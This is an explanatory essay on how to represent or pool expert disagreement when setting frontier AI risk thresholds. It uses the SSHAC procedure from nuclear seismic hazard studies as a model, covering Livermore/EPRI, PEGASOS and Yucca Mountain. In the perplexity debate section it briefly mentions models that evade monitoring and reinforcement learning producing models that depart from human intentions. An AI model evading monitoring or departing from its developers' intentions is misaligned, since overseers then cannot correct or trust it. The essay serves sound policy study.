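# Representing the full spread of expert opinion or pooling it when setting AI risk thresholds

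## What are AI risk thresholds, and where does expert disagreement enter them?

An AI risk threshold is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without stronger protection. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and the governments that regulate them try to set these thresholds in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting such thresholds, and several have since published them. There is no instrument for measuring whether a model has reached a threshold, so developers and regulators have to ask experts. On the gravest risks, the experts' answers can differ by orders of magnitude, and someone has to decide how to handle that disagreement.

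Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Company policies tended to conflate the two. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards, restrictions or a halt. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, combining the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. Older industries have many risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators to keep reducing risks that fall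 between two such figures until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person, company or society is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues list the term as another name for a risk threshold, and the US standards agency NIST uses it that way, but it is useful to distinguish them. Risk tolerance is a value judgement, and a threshold is the figure someone writes down to express it. That figure can express the judgement badly.

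A compute threshold is a cruder kind of limit, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Koessler and colleagues compare the three kinds of threshold. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while capability is harder to measure but a better guide. Risk is what people care about, but they can estimate it least reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the working trigger, and risk thresholds as the basis for setting that trigger.

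### From a level of risk to a level of ability

In their account, a company or regulator derives a capability threshold in three steps. It first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from some factor (such as an AI system's skill at hacking) to actual harm. Finally, it finds the skill level at which the estimated harm would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

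Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, supply the arithmetic for cyberattacks. The yearly harm that an AI system adds is

$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j P_j h_j - N_{0,j} P_{0,j} h_{0,j} \right)$$

where, for each route of attack *j*, *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. The zeros mark the same quantities without AI. A further multiplier allows for the terms of release. It equals 1 for a system open to the public through an online interface, falls when the company restricts access, and can exceed 1 when the company lets anyone download the system and strip out its protections.

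As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year along one route, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the harm without AI is $200 million a year. Suppose the risk threshold allows an AI system to add $100 million a year. If AI changes only the success rate, that rate can rise to 3%, and the capability threshold is the level of skill that would raise it that far. If a second expert believes each success costs $10 million, the same risk threshold allows the success rate to rise by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, even though the amount of added harm considered acceptable hasn't changed.

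Small disagreements about the steps of an attack can also produce a large disagreement about its success rate, because many attacks consist of steps that must all work, and their probabilities multiply. If one expert gives each of five steps a 50% chance and another gives each 60%, their estimates for the whole attack are about 3% and nearly 8%.

This can be only partly carried out today. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative, and say that a mature version would draw on incident data, security tests and expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements and reasons from experts. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and used the speed of AI progress instead. They also report that California's SB-53 defines catastrophic risk by reference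 to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. That definition sets the severity a risk threshold needs but leaves the probability open.

### What the companies have written

Most companies did not calculate their thresholds this way. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still called the thresholds ad hoc.

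Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated research at AI able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anterola and colleagues use this version in their July 2026 comparison, although the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) runs to 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026. Readers had noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant capabilities. Experts who had read the threshold differently from one another would have been answering different questions without knowing it.

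OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for cyber risk at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model would qualify by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

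OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while DeepMind's describes what would happen in the world as a result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting DeepMind's. An expert on computer security can say a good deal about whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold from test results alone. To judge DeepMind's, the expert would also need a view on attackers and their victims, and on what "severe" means.

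### Three questions inside one

To judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, an expert has to answer at least three questions: whether the model has the relevant capability, how much harm would follow, and how much harm is acceptable.

What a model can do is a factual question that experiments can help answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. How much harm the model would cause is also a factual question, but nobody can run an experiment to measure it. The harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

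Whether a risk is acceptable is a question of values. Koessler and colleagues break it into trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A virologist has no special authority on any of them, and people disagree about who does. If an expert is asked only whether a risk is acceptable, the answer mixes two estimates with a preference, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

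Experts can agree about a model's risk of harm but disagree about its capabilities, as happened over Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2026. METR, which evaluates frontier models from outside the companies, examined extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

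A few days later, Anthropic gave two more answers about the same threshold, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. In a securities filing of 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner thinks both can be true, since the first is about one model and the second about where the research is heading. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone polling experts, because "has Anthropic reached its threshold?" had two defensible answers in the same week. Anthropic had already conceded in February, about an earlier version of the threshold, that ruling it out required assessments "more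 subjective than we would like".

### A quarrel over the yardstick

Experts also disagree about what to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, rather than tests of particular skills, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among five equally likely ones. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. OpenAI measured perplexity on a set of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI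 will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But a limit based on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*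 (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

Kaplan also objected that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Another objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

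The two scientists disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's own post had already listed among the difficulties advances outside pretraining and the trouble of comparing laboratories. Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit, though they rate other proposals higher. They share the worry about cheating, and point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods under a cap and to use them all at once if the cap is lifted.

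Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wants perplexity numbers published but thinks they miss at least half the picture. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. Kaplan's objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against using it as one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed.

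An expert's forecast of when AI will cross a limit depends on what the limit measures. If half a panel is forecasting when AI will cause a given level of loss and the other half when it will have fully developed a given capability, they are estimating different quantities, and no rule for combining their answers will fix that.

### Putting uncertainty into numbers

Once the question is fixed, an expert can express uncertainty as a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible answers. The mean is the average of those answers, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Other percentiles work the same way, so an expert sees a 95% chance that the truth is below the 95th percentile. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with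 a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The ends of such an interval are normally the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The mean and median can differ greatly when opinions span orders of magnitude. If three experts put a probability at one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10, the median is one in 1,000 and the mean is about one in 30.

Uncertainty can come from chance or from a lack of knowledge. The roll of a fair die is uncertain because of chance, and more study will not change that. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, as when nobody has checked whether the die is loaded. The total cost of cybercrime last year is already a fixed amount, so uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic, as is uncertainty about whether an existing model has a given ability. When well-informed experts disagree about such questions, their disagreement is evidence of how much is still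 unknown.

Procedures for dealing with that disagreement either try to represent it or pool it. The fullest form of representation is the SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee and developed for earthquake hazard at nuclear plants. A study team builds a distribution meant to cover the views that the informed technical community could defend. Pooling combines the probabilities from a particular panel into one by a stated rule, sometimes after structured discussion. The rule may be a plain average or one that gives more weight to experts with a good record on test questions. If one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in a hundred, a SSHAC team has to judge whether both positions are defensible and how much weight each deserves, whereas a plain average gives about one in 200.

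## How do nuclear seismic studies represent the views of a whole technical community?

In the 1980s, two teams estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. Another team covered most of the same sites for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. Both drew on many earth scientists through formal expert elicitation, but their mean hazard estimates differed significantly for most sites. The SSHAC process grew out of the effort to explain these differences.

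Each study was a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, or PSHA, which estimates how many times a year the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Strong earthquakes are too rare in the eastern United States for anyone to read this frequency off the records. Analysts calculate it from a source model (where earthquakes start, how often and how large) and a ground-motion model (how hard an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance). Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for PSHA*, set out the basic equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

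$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \nu_i \iint P(A > a \mid m, r)\, f_i(m)\, f_i(r \mid m)\, dr\, dm$$

Here *i* runs over the sources, such as faults, and *ν* is the number of earthquakes a year from each source above some minimum size, such as magnitude 5. The functions *f* describe how common different magnitudes *m* and distances *r* are. *P* is the probability that an earthquake of that size, at that distance, shakes the site harder than *a*. The analyst repeats the sum for many values of *a*, and the results form a hazard curve. A yearly frequency of one in 10,000 is about a 0.5% chance over 50 years.

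The equation accounts for chance. Epistemic uncertainty enters through the choice of models and numbers, because experts can reasonably choose differently and each choice gives a different curve.

### Why the two means came apart

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own facilities in the region, measured each study's uncertainty in its standard *DOE-STD-1024-92* (DOE, 1992) by comparing the 85th percentile of the hazard distribution with the median. For shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the 85th percentile was about 3.5 times the median in the EPRI study and about 11.2 times the median in the Livermore study. The two studies' medians generally differed by less than a factor of two.

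Livermore used five ground-motion experts, and one of them, known as Expert 5, accounted for a good part of the spread. Without Expert 5, Livermore's ratio fell from 11.2 to about 7.2. The remaining experts still disagreed enough to keep it at roughly twice EPRI's, and DOE found the same factor of two at every frequency of shaking it examined.

High estimates pull up a mean far more than a median, so a wider distribution tends to have a higher mean even if its median stays put. Suppose that each study's distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the hazard follows a bell curve. If *R* is the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median, then

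$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = \exp\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln R}{1.036}\right)^2\right]$$

With DOE's ratios, the mean would be about 2 times the median for EPRI, 6 times for Livermore without Expert 5, and 15 times with Expert 5. Two studies with the same median would then have means that differed by a factor of about seven, or three without Expert 5. These figures assume lognormal distributions, which the real ones may not have been, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not results from either study. DOE dealt with this problem by basing its correction on the medians, which it regarded as the most stable part of both studies.

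Livermore and EPRI had also consulted their experts differently. Livermore asked individual experts about seismic sources and ground motion separately, then combined their answers. EPRI grouped its source experts into teams, and its own analysts chose a weighted mix of ground-motion models. A ground-motion expert with unusual views could therefore directly influence Livermore's results but not EPRI's.

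In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) list the faults they found in large studies of this kind, of which they analysed these two most closely. The experts spent too little time discussing the issues face to face. Sponsors fixed the rules for combining answers before anyone knew what the answers would look like. Experts were often unsure whether to defend their own theory or judge everybody's, and nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result.

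*Recommendations for PSHA* concludes that differences between hazard studies usually come from process rather than earth science. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. The report concedes that no completely satisfactory explanation of the gap between the two studies had emerged, and it deliberately does not check either study for errors. The DOE figures do fit its account, though. Dropping one of five ground-motion experts cut Livermore's ratio by more than a third, and a finding about earthquakes shouldn't depend that much on who was on the panel.

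### Agreeing about where the field stands

NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some of the people involved wanted it to settle the differences between Livermore and EPRI, but its seven members decided to write a better procedure instead. They agreed that the procedure would be successful if groups that followed it independently got results that overlapped within their bands of uncertainty.

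Much of their procedure depends on what kind of agreement a panel should aim for. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four:

1. Every expert accepts the same model or the same value. All of them say, for example, that the largest possible earthquake on a fault has a magnitude of 7.
2. Every expert holds the same probability distribution for that magnitude.
3. The experts hold different distributions but agree that a particular composite represents them as a group.
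4. The experts agree that a particular composite represents the overall scientific community.

A SSHAC study needs its experts to agree only on the range of views in the technical community. Budnitz and colleagues think this may be the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because a seismologist convinced that the answer is 7 can still accept that many competent colleagues would say 6.5. Seeking this kind of agreement also reduces the pressure on experts to converge. The facilitator tells them at the outset that the purpose is not to pick a winning model, and that the process hasn't failed if they still disagree at the end.

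Budnitz and colleagues also argue on principle that public policy should rest on the judgement of the whole field rather than that of the few people who accepted an invitation to join a panel. A panel may be a poor sample of the field, so the task is to represent the center, body and range of the views that the larger informed technical community would hold if all its members took part in the study. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

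The "informed" community is hypothetical, because most seismologists have never seen the data for a particular site or heard rival modellers argue about it. A SSHAC team therefore has to estimate what they would think if they had, rather than survey what they think now. This estimate is more useful than a poll, but much harder to check.

### Roles and levels

Every expert in a SSHAC study has a defined role. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning. A resource expert explains a set of data, such as a catalogue of past earthquakes, without arguing for any interpretation. An evaluator weighs all the data and models impartially, including any of their own. An integrator builds the distribution that represents the range of views. Under the current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the members of a technical integration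 team act as both evaluators and integrators.

The roles are meant to stay separate even when one person fills several. A member of the integration team can temporarily argue for a model, provided that everyone present knows about the switch and the member then returns to judging impartially. NRC reports that this has worked well. Experts have pointed out weaknesses in their own models and sometimes proposed that the study not use them.

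The committee defined four levels of study. All have the same aim, but the higher ones involve more people and more discussion.

| Level | Who builds the models | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about 2 | Little or none; the team reviews the literature | About 2 |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations with proponents and resource experts | 2 or more |
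| 3 | A team of 5 or more for each main model | At least three workshops | About 4–7 |
| 4 | A panel of 5–10 experts, or 4–6 small teams, for each main model | At least three workshops | 4–7 |

A higher study level mainly gives the regulator more assurance that the study has properly considered the field's data and models and represented the range of defensible views. The largest increase in cost and effort comes between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 3 and 4 give equal assurance but organise the experts differently. At Level 3, a team develops a single model through debate, and all its members must be willing to take responsibility for it. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate model, and a facilitator combines them.

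The sponsor chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator, and weighs the cost against the danger the facility poses, the scientific difficulty and public concern. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC required every operating US plant to reassess its seismic hazard. By 2018 all of them had a Level 3 study to rely on. Following every rule does not guarantee that the regulator will accept a study's result.

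### From the first workshop to the closing letter

A Level 3 study starts with a project plan, a database and some rough calculations to find out which unknowns matter most to the hazard. At the first workshop, the team goes through these unknowns, and resource experts present the available data and its gaps and flaws. If a gap is important and there is time to fill it, the team can recommend new fieldwork, such as dating past movements on a fault. New data can reduce the uncertainty or show that earlier estimates of it were too small.

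The analysts hide the actual hazard figures at this stage and show only relative effects, to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. A power company may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking. An expert who knows how the early results compare with that limit could unintentionally favour a model whose results stay below it.

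At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present and defend them, one after another where possible. The integration team questions each proponent about the model's assumptions, weaknesses and support in the wider field. The team's leader makes sure that the team also hears the views of proponents who cannot attend, and helps those who do attend to present their models, so that the team does not judge a model by its proponent's skill as a presenter.

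The team does most of its work between the workshops, in closed meetings that usually last three to five days. It compares the models with the data, drops some, adjusts others and often builds new ones, because published models rarely cover everything needed for a site. It then gives a preliminary model to an analyst, who calculates the hazard.

At the third workshop, the team gets feedback on that preliminary model. The analyst shows which assumptions change the result and which contribute most to its uncertainty, this time with the real figures. The team should use this feedback to decide where to focus its remaining effort, but NRC warns against using it as an excuse to trim the distribution. NRC also advises teams not to write up the preliminary model in detail, since experts who have spent weeks documenting a position become reluctant to change it.

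A panel of independent peer reviewers follows the whole study, because correcting an oversight found only at the end could mean repeating almost the entire project. This is called participatory peer review. The reviewers observe the first two workshops and comment in writing after each. At the third, they question the team directly. They judge whether the team considered all the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons for its choices, not whether they agree with its model. After the third workshop, the team finalises its model, explains it to the reviewers, runs the last calculations and writes the report. The study ends with a closure letter in which the panel says whether the team met the requirements.

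A Level 4 study has the same three workshops, but the facilitator also works with each expert separately between them. In the original design, described by Budnitz and colleagues, each expert first acts as an independent evaluator and gives his or her own distribution, then acts as an integrator and estimates the distribution of the whole informed community. An expert might personally put a 70% probability on one model but think that the community, given the same evidence, would put it at 40%. The facilitator uses both sets of answers to build the composite, takes responsibility for it and has to defend it.

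SSHAC experts are supposed to learn during the study and change their minds when they have reason to. In ordinary expert elicitation, by contrast, the interviewer assumes that the experts already have their answers and only need help expressing them as probabilities.

### Working through a logic tree

The integration team records its judgements in a logic tree, a branching diagram of alternative models and values in which each branch has a weight. The weights at each fork add up to 1. Each path through the tree is one complete set of choices, and its weight is the product of its branches' weights. An analyst calculates the hazard separately for every path.

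Suppose a team has two source models, A (weighted 0.6) and B (0.4), and two ground-motion models, C (0.7) and D (0.3). Pairing each source model with each ground-motion model gives four paths, each of which predicts the annual frequency of shaking stronger than a level that worries the plant's engineers.

| Models | Weight of path | Yearly frequency, per 100,000 | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
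| A and C | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| A and D | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 4 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 5 | 1.40 |
| B and D | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 30 | 3.60 |

The mean is the sum of the last column, about 6.1 per 100,000. To find the median, the analyst adds the weights, starting from the lowest frequency, until they reach one half. The first path brings the total to 0.42 and the second to 0.60, so the median is 4 per 100,000. The combination of B and D has only 12% of the weight but contributes 59% of the mean, so the mean is higher than three of the four predictions. Livermore's mean would have been raised by its wide upper tail in much the same way. A SSHAC team provides the entire weighted set of results, from which a regulator can take the mean, the median or any other percentile.

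Real trees are much larger. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear sites, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches. Level 4 trees grow especially fast because each expert builds one and the facilitator combines them. Analysts sometimes cut branches that seem to have little influence. NRC discourages this, partly because branches that hardly matter alone can matter in combination, and partly because the experts may no longer recognise the simplified model as theirs.

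Adding branches to a logic tree doesn't necessarily widen the spread of opinion it covers, because a team could include ten published ground-motion models that all make nearly the same prediction. Several recent studies have avoided this by starting from a single "backbone" model and scaling it up and down. The branches then cover a range of shaking that the team chose deliberately, and anyone can see how the weights translate into a distribution of outcomes.

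### Equal weights and the lone dissenter

At Level 4 the facilitator must also decide how much weight each expert gets. Equal weights are the usual choice, but Budnitz and colleagues hold that they make sense only when the experts are equally informed, equally credible, and either completely independent of one another or about equally dependent. If three of five experts learned the same model from the same teacher, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate opinions, but equal weights would still count it three times.

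Seismologists read the same journals, so it is unrealistic to expect their judgments to be completely independent. The facilitator instead tries to make them equally dependent, by making sure that everyone has the same data, hears the same proponents and understands everyone else's reasoning. One technique is to treat an argument as understood only when each listener can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not the listener agrees. But a mistake in the shared data will reach every expert.

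Experts have equal weight as evaluators, but each can weight the models unequally, for example by giving one model 0.9 and another zero. If the conditions for equal weights fail, the facilitator can assign the experts unequal ones. The facilitator can also drop fixed weights and describe the community's distribution more loosely, which Budnitz and colleagues call "weighing" rather than "weighting". In carefully controlled circumstances, the facilitator can remove an expert.

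Outliers are the difficult case. The word usually means an estimate far from the rest of the panel's, whether or not it is well supported. Budnitz and colleagues use it only for an expert who is far from the others and cannot back up the position with data or reasoning that they find solid. They recall a study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale of damage, would occur throughout the northeastern United States.

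On a panel of five, an expert with an outlying view holds one-fifth of the weight. If the aim were only to represent the panel, the facilitator could not reduce that share without imposing a personal opinion. Because the aim is to represent the whole community, the facilitator can ask the panel how many other seismologists would take the same view. If everyone, including the outlier, agrees that about one in a hundred would, the facilitator can give the view a weight of one in a hundred while still treating it as just as credible as anyone else's.

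For example, suppose four panelists put the yearly probability of an event at one in 10,000 and the fifth puts it at one in 100. With equal weights, the mean is about one in 480. If the fifth panelist gets a weight of only 1%, the mean is about one in 5,000, and that panelist's estimate still accounts for half of it.

This solution works well when an expert's position has no support. It is less convincing when the expert has new evidence that hardly anyone else has seen, because the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is right. The idea of an informed community partly addresses this, since the weight should reflect how many experts would hold the view after examining the evidence. For a good argument, that could be far more than hold it today. But nobody can count those experts, so the weight depends on the panel's guess about how many of them the dissenter would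 persuade.

### From an informed community to defensible interpretations

NRC's current guidance replaces the committee's goal of representing the views of the informed technical community with that of representing the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The integration team still has to consider everything the wider field has proposed, but it now decides whether the evidence can support each interpretation and no longer has to imagine how opinion would be divided in a hypothetical community. This is easier to do and to review, since reviewers can assess a technical argument but have no way to check imagined opinions.

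NRC says that a team need not include every available interpretation and must remove those it finds not credible. The team may not keep an indefensible model at a very low weight just to appear inclusive. According to NRC, such token weights undermine the purpose of evaluating the models, complicate the calculations for no benefit, and can change the hazard estimate in unintended ways.

The panel in which one expert's estimate was a hundred times higher than the others' illustrates the last of these reasons. At a weight of one in a hundred, that estimate doubled the mean. If the integration team found it indefensible, they would give it zero weight, and the mean would fall back to one in 10,000. If they found it unusual but defensible, they would keep it at whatever weight the evidence justified. Similarly, if the team rejected ground-motion model D in the logic tree, only A with C and B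 with C would remain, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The mean would fall from 6.1 to 2.6 per 100,000, and the median from 4 to 1.

A SSHAC study preserves only the disagreements that its team of experts judges worth preserving. Several rules limit how far the team can abuse this power. The team must hear a model's proponents before rejecting the model, give written reasons for every exclusion and every weight, and satisfy reviewers who have followed the work from the beginning. These rules protect a minority view from being ignored or dismissed without a reason, but they offer less protection if the team and its reviewers share the same mistaken assumption.

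The NRC also warns of the opposite error, that distributions may be too narrow. People tend to underestimate how much they don't know, and a team that considers only published models may miss possibilities that nobody has published. The team may therefore have to add its own models to cover the full range.

NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the center, body and range of defensible interpretations. If such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. A regulator has to rely on evidence that the team followed the procedure and on the reviewers' judgement that it did so properly.

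## Has the seismic procedure captured the spread it aims for?

No test can settle whether a SSHAC study captured the full range of defensible views, but we can examine the record of completed studies. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) describe six studies in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, their review for the NRC of the first twelve years of higher-level work.

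| Study | Level | Duration | Who built the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, volcanoes (1996) | 4 | 3 years | 10 experts |
| Yucca Mountain, earthquakes (1998) | 4 | 4 years | 6 teams of 3 for sources, 7 experts for ground motion |
| PEGASOS, Switzerland (2004) | 4 | 4 years | 4 teams of 3 for sources, 5 experts for ground motion, 4 for soil effects |
| EPRI, ground motion in eastern North America (2004) | 3 | 4 years | 1 team of 3 |
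| Yucca Mountain, volcanoes, update (2008) | 4 | 4 years, one of them for drilling | 8 experts |
| Central and eastern US, sources (begun 2008) | 3 | 2 years planned | 1 team of about 15 |

EPRI chose Level 3 to avoid the high cost of Level 4. But its team kept taking its models back to the proponents for review, so the study became more like a Level 4 study and took as long as one.

### Yucca Mountain

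Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, was the planned burial site for highly radioactive US waste. For the first volcano study, the organisers picked ten experts from 70 candidates. An aerial magnetic survey then suggested that unrecognised volcanic centres might lie under the sediment west of the mountain. DOE and the NRC agreed to drill and update the study, and eight experts made completely new assessments.

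This is the closest any of the six studies came to a repeat, but it can't show whether a second panel would have agreed with the first. The facilitators were the same, but the evidence now included new data, which could explain any difference in the results.

The earthquake study had a problem at very low probabilities. Analysts extended its results to a frequency of one in 100 million a year, which is still a one in 10,000 chance over the 10,000 years that the repository had to remain safe. At that frequency, the calculated shaking was extremely strong. Ground-motion models usually describe the logarithm of the shaking with a bell curve, which has no upper limit. If the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural logarithms, shaking three standard deviations above the median is six times as strong as the median, and at five it is 20 times as strong. The rarer the event, the further above the median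 the analyst has to go, whether or not rock can transmit shaking that strong.

DOE paid for a five-year research programme on extreme ground motion. Researchers studied the physical limits of shaking and fragile geological structures, which are useful because one that is still standing can't have been through shaking strong enough to break it. A panel's disagreements would not necessarily have exposed this problem, since its experts may all use the same kind of curve.

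### PEGASOS and its first critic

The Swiss nuclear regulator required the owners of the country's four nuclear plants to commission a Level 4 study, PEGASOS, which was the first SSHAC study outside the United States. Its evaluators were all European, but its facilitators were Americans who had worked on the Yucca Mountain earthquake study, because nobody in Europe had equivalent experience. After what had happened at Yucca Mountain, the PEGASOS experts also estimated the maximum shaking that rock and soil could produce.

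The study ended in 2004, and Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at Gösgen, one of the four plants, soon attacked it. In *Expert Judgement Methods*, a lecture given in February 2005, Klügel (2005) said that PEGASOS had "failed to provide results meaningful for decision making". He compared anyone trying to use such flat probability curves to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it cannot choose. He thought one might as well ask experts for an upper and a lower limit and treat everything in between as equally likely. He also demanded "empirical control", the risk analyst Roger Cooke's requirement that expert probabilities can, in principle, be checked against observations.

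The first complaint is weak on its own, because a wide distribution is correct when knowledge is poor, even if it is inconvenient. The demand for empirical control is much harder to dismiss.

Klügel also published a paper with what he presented as validation exercises. Ten scientists, including Norman Abrahamson and Kevin Coppersmith, two of the technical leaders of PEGASOS, replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They objected that the exercises validated nothing because they were just further hazard calculations, often based on questionable assumptions, and that their different answers had no particular significance. This is a good reply, because a second model is not an observation. It applies equally when a SSHAC team defends its results by citing another model that agrees with them.

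Later work partly supported Klügel on the width of the distribution. The regulator's 2004 review concluded that the spread might be somewhat too wide, mainly because the experts had assessed rock and soil separately. Abrahamson and Coppersmith later acknowledged that PEGASOS had counted some of the uncertainty about soil effects twice. Part of its spread therefore came from how the study was divided up rather than from anyone's scientific opinion.

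### The Refinement Project

The plant operators' association, swissnuclear, paid for a second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project. Its experts started work in September 2008, and it submitted its summary report in December 2013. The project was meant to reduce the uncertainty with new boreholes, soil tests and ground-motion models. Its managers expected the earthquake sources to matter little and planned only a limited update to include a new Swiss earthquake catalogue.

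The catalogue turned out to matter a good deal. Large earthquakes are rare in Switzerland, so a source team has to extrapolate from small ones, usually with the Gutenberg–Richter relation

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude *M* or more, *a* sets the overall level of activity and *b* sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. The new catalogue reduced magnitudes above 4 by 0.1. With *b* equal to 1, that alone lowers the estimated rate at a given magnitude by about a fifth. The catalogue also changed how small magnitudes were converted to a common scale, which tended to raise *b*. If a team holds the rate at magnitude 3 fixed and raises *b* from 0.9 to 1.0, its estimated rate at magnitude 6.5 falls by more than half.

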